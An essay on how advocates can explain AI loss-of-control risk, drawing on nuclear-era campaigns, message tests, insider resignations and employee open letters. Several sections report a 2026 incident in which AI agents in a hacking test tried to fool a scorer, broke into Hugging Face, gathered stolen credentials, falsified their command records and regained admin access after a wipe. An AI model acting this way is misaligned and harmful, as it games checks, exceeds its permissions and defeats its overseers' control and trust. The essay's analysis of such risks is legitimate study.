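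Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power, money and access, and a system can reach hardly any goal once it is switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would seek the same means of reaching them.

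Finally, the danger depends on how capable the system is. Engineers can notice and correct a weak system that behaves like this. The fear is that a system very good at planning, hacking and persuasion could hide what it was doing or copy itself elsewhere, and that its operators would find out too late to retrain or stop it.

A listener can doubt any of these steps, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Someone who gives each of the three a 70% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion only about a 34% chance. At 50% each, the figure is about 13%. The steps are probably not independent, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show how a fairly sympathetic listener can remain unconvinced. Someone who heard in 1946 that an atomic bomb would destroy a city was much less likely to remain unconvinced.

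### What OpenAI's agents did and what they wanted

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a well-documented case that bears on these steps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that the models write out before they act. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

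Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag. But they wrote in their reasoning that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up that check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool the nonexistent check, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

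This fits the early part of the argument quite well. OpenAI had not asked the agents to pass by any means necessary, and they collected stolen credentials and wider internet access along the way. The evidence on whether the agents resisted being stopped is mixed. Some saved their notes so that their work would survive a reset of their computing environment. Others helped the group at the expense of their own chances. One agent ran an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, after another had told it to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents wrote that they would wait.

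The break-in was not in dispute, but the explanation for it changed within weeks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's first account, that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. In August METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Many agents had already written that their tasks had no proper solution. Investigators can tell that an agent acted outside its instructions by comparing them with the record of most of what it did, but they have to infer what it wanted, which is presumably why METR wrote "seemed".

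That inference has some weaknesses. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not read all the transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. METR also did not investigate how training produced the behaviour. The agents' reasoning suggested that they joined the attack partly to help their "peers", but an OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. The apparent loyalty may therefore be a trained habit that carried over to a situation nobody had planned for.

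Advocates can safely say that hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems and that this was outside their task. Saying that the agents set out to deceive people would overstate the evidence. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' own commands, but wherever METR saw agents explain why they wanted to alter records, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer. The falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to spot. A more thorough falsification could mislead a human auditor, whatever its purpose.

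### Whether talk of goals treats machines as people

Sceptics object that words such as "goal" and "want" treat a computer program as a person. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it writes as people do. When one of OpenAI's agents found the others' messages, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", but those words are weak evidence that it felt excited. Animals struggle to stay alive because evolution removed the ones that did not, and sceptics see nothing in a language model's training that would give it a similar drive.

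Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, with communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator as useful ways to do it.

The loss-of-control argument can be explained without describing a system in human terms. The system only has to keep choosing actions that lead to some result and look for another route when someone blocks the first. A chess program doesn't want anything in the human sense, but it will still take an opponent's queen. OpenAI's agents looked for another route when Hugging Face rejected some of their connections as coming from bots.

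Sceptics have a stronger case when they question how far such behaviour extends. An agent that pursues a test score for several days may carry no goal into its next job, whereas the feared catastrophe probably requires a system that pursues a goal across many situations. According to a company statement quoted by Defense One (2026), the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by "over 100x" in some cases when they ran with ChatGPT's normal settings and instructions. This gives the sceptics some support, because it suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on circumstances. But companies run agents in very large numbers. If a fault occurred once in a thousand runs, a hundredfold improvement would still leave ten cases in every million.

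Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer. They have a stake in the dispute, since they published the essay on Mechanize's website in reply to critics who say their work will destroy the world. A reader objected that they would accept only empirical evidence, which rules out most reasoning about a system that does not exist yet. Both sides have a point. Since July 2026 there has been real evidence that agents will pursue a goal nobody intended and gather access to reach it. There is far less evidence for the last step in the argument, that people could not stop such agents, because Hugging Face shut them out.

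### Where listeners stop agreeing

The message tests of 2025 and 2026 suggest where people stop following the argument, although they did not take people through it one step at a time. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (danger to human survival). In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

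Of the six themes, jobs did best and children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest results. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The method only ranks the messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Because each theme had only three messages, one low-scoring message could lower the theme's average. The message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did this to the mental health theme.

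Warnings about catastrophe did better in two experiments that did not force people to choose between messages. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, researchers showed different accounts of AI to more than 10,000 people. Accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, though people still worried more about present harms such as job losses, bias and disinformation. In a pilot that Noah Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These people were judging their own change of mind just after reading material designed to change it, so the figures probably overstate the lasting effect.

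Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak result on existential risk. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. These explanations come from earlier psychology, and the message test did not check them. The first also fits poorly with nuclear history, since campaigners against the bomb talked about death constantly and *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the film's audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many people still remembered cities in ruins after the Second World War. The film also did not have to explain why nuclear missiles are dangerous.

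Films about AI usually explain why the machine turns on people by making it evil. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious held two rounds of dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. The rounds took place in late July and August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women. The first script cited warnings by the heads of AI companies, but many participants, especially conservatives, still found catastrophe implausible. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect".

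Engagious gave no sample size or measure of that effect, and it made other changes between the rounds. The new script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The Hugging Face story may well have produced the effect, but the test cannot separate its influence from that of the other changes.

These results suggest that people readily believe AI can cause harm, but start to doubt when they hear that it might act against human beings on its own. A real case helps overcome that doubt. It is less clear whether it also helps people believe that they might be unable to turn the AI off. One of the six policies that Engagious described to participants would require companies to have a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis. People who support the switch may assume that it would work, but the loss-of-control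 argument is that it might not.

The words "loss of control" also cover more than one fear. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking compared concerns about AI and listed handing major decisions to AI separately from superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in essentially every field. Someone can worry that officials leave too many decisions to computers without believing that a computer would resist being turned off. A pollster who asks only about "losing control" will count that person as believing the whole argument.

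Advocates could avoid the difficulty of explaining this danger by campaigning on jobs and children instead. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend this and expect the pressure to produce broader rules on AI. But in their own focus groups, participants who worried about their jobs often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely thought of political action. The 1963 nuclear test ban dealt with fallout but did not stop the arms race. Similarly, a campaign about chatbots and children could win good rules for chatbots without restricting the training of frontier models.

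Participants in both Engagious rounds supported specific policies, and in the first round they did so whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates may therefore not need to persuade people of the whole argument to get incident reporting or government testing. But none of the six policies would have stopped a company from training a more powerful model, and the results do not show whether people would support such a restriction without accepting the argument about loss of control.

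### A weapon is also a prize

Comparing AI to a nuclear weapon makes the danger sound serious, but it also suggests that whoever owns the AI controls it. A country with a bomb can threaten others and deter attacks, so a government that hears of a powerful new weapon has a reason to get it first. The loss-of-control argument implies instead that if nobody can reliably control the system, the country that builds it first puts itself in danger.

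The comparison also suggests that AI development has a finishing line. AI Frontiers points out that the strategic value of a nuclear weapon is binary, since a state either has one or does not, and even an old and crude one changes its position in the world. The value of AI rises by degrees. People who talk of a race to "get" advanced AI are treating it like the bomb, and they imply that whoever gets it first has won.

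American officials have used the comparison in this way. In War on the Rocks in September 2026, Gibbons collected official examples and treated the "Manhattan Project" framing as one of three neglected parts of the nuclear analogy. She writes in her subtitle that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes another example, a post by the US Department of Energy: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN." Gibbons herself wants the US government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

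Some critics blame the people who gave the warnings. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that activists who want to slow AI have only accelerated it in the past and are on track to do so again. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people predicting the very early arrival of AI with general human abilities drowned out calmer forecasts until the government believed them and tried to seize the technology. Marcus himself wants more work on AI safety, so this kind of criticism can also come from people who share the advocates' concern.

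The replies defend the aim of slowing down more than they dispute the history. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, said that Landau-Taylor had mistaken the purpose, because most people who want more time want it for technical research on making AI safe, which accumulates, and less for building institutions. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum conceded that safety leaders had made poor decisions, but argued that a dangerous technology would probably do limited damage before it did anything worse, and that slower progress would leave time to learn from that damage. Both replies give reasons to want a slowdown, but neither shows that the warnings helped to bring one about.

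It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed to the race. Companies expected large profits from AI, and the American government worried about China, so both had reasons to hurry whatever the advocates said. But in the nuclear case, a warning did help start the American programme. In 1939 Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped write, telling Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. A commentary in Common Dreams uses the same history to argue against racing, because scientists kept building the bomb to beat Germany even after the German threat had largely subsided.

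Comparisons with other parts of nuclear history are less likely to make AI sound like a prize to be won. CISAC proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison than all-out nuclear war, because nuclear winter would result from uncertain disruptions to many connected systems. CISAC applies the comparison to present harms such as disinformation, but it also suits loss of control, since a nuclear winter would hurt even the country that fired first. The comparison may be too complicated for a campaign slogan.

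None of the message tests described above compared a warning that mentions nuclear weapons with the same warning without them. An experiment could do this fairly cheaply by showing one group a plain warning about AI, another the same warning with a comparison to the atomic bomb, and a third the warning with a comparison to a nuclear accident. The researchers would need to measure both support for limits on AI and support for making sure that the United States builds it first. If the bomb comparison raised both, advocates would know that it was drawing attention to their warning but also increasing support for a race.

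### Accidents that nobody intended

Nuclear campaigners sometimes had to explain a danger that no one intended. In November 1979, a training exercise on American military computers made a large Soviet missile attack appear on warning screens. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. A listener could understand either story without believing that any person or machine was evil. AI advocates can also use these stories to explain how a system can do something terrible while everyone involved is trying to prevent it.

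The comparison works less well for remedies. Governments could reduce the risk of accidental war with locks on weapons, better sensors and a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Unlike a faulty sensor, an AI system may look for a way round the repair. In early July 2026, after AI agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal servers, the company moved to a fresh copy of the server, wiping the messages the agents had left for one another. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, according to METR, agents had begun leaving messages on the new copy, and by 13 July they had administrator access again.

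## Independent atomic scientists and researchers employed by AI companies

Few people can check the argument about loss of control for themselves, so most have to decide whether to trust the person making it. An expert is more persuasive if she knows the subject firsthand and gains nothing when people believe her. It also helps if she loses something by speaking, because people seldom give up money or a career for a claim they think is false.

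A warning can be much stronger evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives up a fortune to deliver it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the head of an AI company sincerely fears the technology. There is a 60% chance that he would warn the public if he feared it and a 40% chance if he did not, since the warning also makes his product sound powerful. Hearing the warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 60%. Suppose the listener is equally unsure about a researcher, who has a 2% chance of giving up a fortune to deliver the same warning if she is sincere and a 0.1% chance if she is not. If she does, the listener should be about 95% sure that she means it. She may still be wrong about AI, because her sacrifice is evidence only of her sincerity.

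### The scientists' campaign of 1945 and 1946

Before Hiroshima, scientists on the Manhattan Project could warn only officials, and the public heard nothing of their warnings until after the war. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote the Franck Report for the Secretary of War. The report predicted that the United States would keep its lead for only a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. It proposed first showing the bomb to observers from other countries, in a desert or on a barren island. Days later four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July about 70 scientists signed Leo Szilard's petition to Truman, but it never reached the president.

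Once the war ended, the scientists could organise. Groups from Chicago, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and New York formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists that autumn and fought the May–Johnson bill in Congress, which War Department lawyers had drafted. The bill would have put atomic research under a part-time commission, let serving military officers hold its top posts, and set long prison terms for security breaches. The House committee in charge planned only one day of hearings. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence backed the bill because they wanted a law quickly.

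Many younger scientists broke with them. They travelled to Washington, taught members of Congress basic nuclear physics, wrote to newspapers and got the committee to hold a second day of hearings. Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a rival bill to create a full-time civilian commission. Truman came to support it and signed it as the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946.

The scientists could do this partly because most of them had joined the project only for the war and had university posts to go back to. Once there, they no longer answered to an Army general, and their pay did not depend on how many bombs the country built. The government's published history of the project also gave them a rough guide to what they could safely discuss. Their knowledge would stay useful for years because the effect of a bomb on a city would not change.

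The atomic scientists did have interests of their own. The May–Johnson bill threatened their working lives, and they won the fight against it but lost the larger one over international control of atomic energy.

### What secrecy and government money did to the atomic scientists

The law that the atomic scientists had helped to pass soon restricted what they could say. Congress toughened the bill's secrecy rules during the spy scare of early 1946. The Act gave the government a monopoly on fissile material and made nearly all information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a professor working alone, produced it. Anyone who passed on such information with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

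Scientists who wanted to influence weapons policy needed a security clearance, and then could not tell the public what they advised. In October 1949 a committee under Oppenheimer secretly recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The following spring the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue containing the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the bomb, although the magazine's publisher said the information was already public.

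University jobs gave physicists less independence as the Cold War went on. By 1949 the military and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied nearly all federal money for university research in the physical sciences, so a physicist who left Los Alamos for a university could still depend on the laboratory's funders.

In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, citing his past Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing in the spring of 1954, a three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commissioners agreed by four to one. Oppenheimer remained director of an independent research institute, but he lost his access to secrets and his role as an adviser. Other scientists could see that they might lose the same things if they opposed a weapon in a confidential meeting. The US government annulled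 the decision in 2022, long after his death.

Very few people left the Manhattan Project in protest. The mathematician Y Cooper writes in Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* that only Joseph Rotblat did. He left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, and agreed to tell colleagues that his reasons were personal. He became a leading campaigner only after the war. AI advocates who compare today's researchers with the atomic scientists should therefore have in mind the year after August 1945, when the scientists were unusually free. During the war and in the 1950s, their position was closer to that of a company employee.

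### Where AI researchers work and what they own

Most people with first-hand knowledge of frontier AI work for the companies that build it. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) reported in *Science* that industry hired about 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies also built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. The first people to learn of a problem with a new model are therefore usually company employees.

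A researcher who leaves an AI company can join a university, but few universities can afford the computers needed to train a frontier model. Some critics move to a competitor instead. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic* lists eleven people who left OpenAI or Anthropic with public complaints before September 2026. At least three, Benjamin Mann, Jan Leike and Todor Markov, left OpenAI and now work at Anthropic. They may have moved because they think Anthropic is safer, but a sceptic can easily see their criticism of OpenAI as criticism from a competitor.

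AI researchers often own part of the company they work for, whereas atomic scientists drew salaries and owned no share in the bomb. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its employees held about $232 billion in equity at the offering price, or roughly $44 million each, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Holdings varied widely. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 2,800 of about 5,300 employees held more than $10 million and 96% more than $1 million. Another firm, Sacra, counted only shares and options that people had already earned, and estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million.

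Equity mainly affects when people speak. Companies hand it over in stages, so an employee can become much richer by waiting a few more months to resign, which also delays the warning. At Anthropic, ordinary employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the company's annual results. Someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to lose a job, so the sale may free some people to talk. But they will still hold more than half of their shares and will lose money if what they say lowers the share price.

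Contracts affect what AI company employees say about their employers. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and threatened to take back equity they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, refused to sign to keep the right to criticise the company. He later said the equity had been most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists published the terms, and he kept his equity. While the terms were in force, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed.

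Researchers at AI companies are still bound by ordinary confidentiality agreements, which make it harder for them to give details. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he wrote that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. El Observador noted that he gave no concrete examples. Readers cannot tell whether he was protecting confidential information or had no striking example to give.

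Insiders also see models that nobody outside can study. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI told Fortune it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. A professor with no ties to the company could speak freely about that model but would know little about it. People who leave a company also lose their access, and models change so fast that what they know is soon out of date, whereas a physicist who left Los Alamos in 1945 had much longer to make his case.

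### The "Right to Warn" letter and the laws since

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter called "A Right to Warn". The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. The group complained that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns" except to the companies themselves. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to support open criticism. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that they also wanted protection from retaliation. Existing laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and building an AI system that might be dangerous was not a crime.

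California has since closed part of that gap. A law that took effect in January 2026 bars companies that build frontier models from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

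The California law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. It does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. It would therefore do little to protect a researcher on another team who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, and many of the warnings in 2026 were about the industry as a whole.

### The resignations of 2026

The people who resigned in 2026 had different reasons for leaving. In February Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT would lead the company to manipulate its users, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over its agreement with the Pentagon. She wanted more discussion of surveillance and of weapons that kill without human approval. Neither was mainly warning about loss of control, so the total number of resignations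 overstates how many insiders left over that danger.

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September he wrote on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quoted him as saying that executives and senior researchers chose sober words for the press and admitted their fear in private. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first equity after six. By then his post had more than 115 million views.

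He gave up money by not waiting two more months to leave, which makes it hard to dismiss him as a salesman for Anthropic. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too. His claims were also narrower than many headlines. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what pressure to race would do in future. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

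His resignation prompted current employees of AI companies to speak out. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind and Julie Steele of OpenAI also posted warnings that week. An Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told the New York Times, in a report republished by The Irish Times as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), that people had long feared seeming too alarmist. On this account, embarrassment as well as contracts and money had kept researchers quiet, and one person speaking out made it easier for others to do so.

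*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention after Coxon's post. It attributes the surge partly to company heads' calls for a slowdown that same week, so Coxon can't be credited with all of it. Still, the attention was far greater than Rotblat received. AI researchers have an advantage over wartime physicists in that Coxon could publish his reasons on the day he left, while Rotblat worked under military secrecy and could explain himself only years later.

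### "Pacing the Frontier"

Coxon had already signed a milder warning, "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported them, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

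The signers did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, told Nolan that many of them did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later. Their request was vaguer than the freeze.

A copy of that day's signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total soon passed 1,200. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Using slightly later counts and staff numbers from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. His figures appear in the blogger thezvi's commentary, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. These shares are rough, and the staff totals may include many people who do no research. The shares do not show that most employees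 agreed with the letter or that those who did not sign disagreed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had also helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The companies' involvement makes the statement weaker evidence of independent judgement than the fight over the May–Johnson bill, in which younger scientists publicly opposed the famous physicists who had led them. Even with the companies' approval, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid attention online, but others probably worried about their careers.

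Nate Soares, who runs an institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the statement understated the danger. He objected to its opening line, that AI "could help create a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed". He argued that if bridge engineers disagreed over whether their bridge was likely to collapse, nobody would let them start with how much it could improve people's commutes. thezvi agreed that the wording was soft but thought it was the right choice, because fewer people would have signed a blunter statement.

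Coxon's own record shows that softer wording can leave out stronger demands. In July, while still an employee, he signed a joint letter requesting tools. In September, after resigning, he said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. In November he joined a protest outside Anthropic's offices and called for a ban on self-improving AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Employment need not explain all of the difference, since his views may have hardened over those months and a joint letter is always a compromise.

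### Scientists and evaluators outside the companies

Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who do not work for AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He was 75 and already famous, so leaving was less risky for him than it would be for a researcher early in their career. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, stayed at the University of Montreal and leads the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review supported by many governments. Their position is the closest in AI to that of the atomic scientists in 1946.

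Warnings from independent AI researchers are weaker than those of the atomic scientists because the researchers normally cannot examine unreleased models, and experts of similar standing contradict them. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for computing with Hinton and Bengio, thinks fears of extinction are badly mistaken. In 1946 physicists disagreed about policy, but no serious physicist doubted that an atomic bomb would destroy a city.

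Surveys suggest that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers but far from universal. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Coxon wrote as if the people building AI shared one belief. The survey does not refute him, because it reached beyond the companies he knew, but it is a reason to quote him as evidence of his colleagues' fears and to cite the survey for the wider field.

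Outside evaluators can supply some of the knowledge that professors lack. METR's investigators read internal transcripts that no university researcher could have obtained. But they needed OpenAI's permission and had only six days. An evaluator who depends on a company's invitation has some reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody asks for a favourable report. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not have that incentive.

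### Whether people believe warnings from AI companies

Coxon felt he had to write that his post was "not a marketing stunt". The suspicion is understandable, because a company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and strict rules could keep smaller competitors out. A recent Common Dreams commentary calls the people who run AI companies "modern architects of Armageddon" and treats their fortunes as part of the case against them. Nobody could plausibly have accused the atomic scientists of advertising the bomb, because the US government was its only customer.

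Some events of 2026 fit the suspicion. Months of warnings did not scare investors away from Anthropic, whose shares ended their first day of trading 17% above the offering price, so its executives could talk about danger without obviously harming the company. But a reputation for dangerous products can also hurt a company's business. Nolan reported that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks under export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models because of what it could do. The government was reacting to the models' abilities, not to anyone's warnings, but a company that wanted only to sell its products would still have reason to play those abilities down.

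Surveys show that the public trusts universities more than companies on AI. In a 2023 survey of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries by the University of Queensland and KPMG, between 76% and 82% were confident that their national universities, research institutions and defence organisations would develop and govern AI in the public's interest. Respondents had the least confidence in governments and commercial organisations. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, only 31% of Americans trusted businesses even somewhat to use AI responsibly.

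These researchers asked whom people trusted to run AI, not whose warnings about it they believed. An employee who contradicts her company may be more credible than the company, and perhaps more credible than a professor, because she has seen the systems and has something to lose. Engagious dropped warnings by company heads from its script after many participants found catastrophe implausible, but it did not test the same words from a professor or a former employee, so advocates are still guessing which messenger works best. The surveys do give them a reason to quote company heads last. A campaigner could start with Bengio or someone like Coxon, then quote Amodei to show that even the industry concedes the point.

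### What staff can make a company do

Although employment otherwise looks like a handicap, researchers who still work for an AI company can put pressure on it. Most atomic scientists could no longer put such pressure on the government after 1945, because it already had the bomb and could find others to improve it. Bethe at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, and the programme went ahead without him until he joined after the Korean War began. AI companies, by contrast, need their researchers to build the next model, and competitors are eager to hire those researchers.

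Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September 2026 and told people thinking of resigning to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition wants workers to act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. In the same week, staff at several companies urged their executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times.

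Staff won a similar fight in 2018, when thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that analysed drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon gave the work to other companies. In early 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to relax their limits on military uses, hundreds of people from Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI still reached an agreement with the Pentagon, the one over which Kalinowski resigned.

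The largest show of staff power at an AI company reversed the firing of a chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within days. They had several motives, including loyalty, but many also stood to lose money if a planned sale of their shares collapsed. Employees can force a decision on a company when nearly all of them want the same thing. Nobody has shown that nearly all of them want to slow AI development, and in 2026 their equity gives them far more to lose than it did in 2023.

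This leverage may also be temporary. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing most of the code in its own software. If AI takes over more of the research as well, companies will need fewer researchers, and a threat to resign will matter less. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were worried about this kind of automation, so they have a reason to use their influence before it happens.

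## Companies rather than governments as the developers

Employees can pressure an AI company because the company decides what to build next. The US government made that decision for nuclear weapons, so campaigners aimed nearly all their efforts at Washington. People who want to slow frontier AI have to persuade several competing companies or get a government to constrain all of them.

### How government ownership helped the campaigns

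The Atomic Energy Commission took over the American nuclear programme from the Army on 1 January 1947. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it owned the fissile material and the plants that made it, and no company could legally build a bomb independently.

A decision to stop could therefore take effect quickly. In August 1958, after years of public alarm about fallout, President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests if the Soviet Union did the same, and American testing stopped at the end of October. He didn't need a new law or inspectors to check that American companies obeyed, because everyone who could carry out a test worked for the government. The pause lasted until 1961, when the Soviet Union started testing again and the United States followed.

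Congress could limit nuclear weapons through the budget. When it stopped at 50 MX missiles, the manufacturers could not sell more to anyone else. Treaties were just as direct. The Limited Test Ban Treaty bound the US government, and nobody else in the country had bombs to test. Campaigners often lost in Washington, but when they won, they did not also have to persuade a group of companies.

### The boycott of General Electric

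Private contractors did much of the work on nuclear weapons. General Electric (GE) ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for almost two decades. It later made neutron generators, which help start the chain reaction in a warhead, at a government plant in Florida. GE also sold light bulbs and refrigerators, so ordinary people could boycott it.

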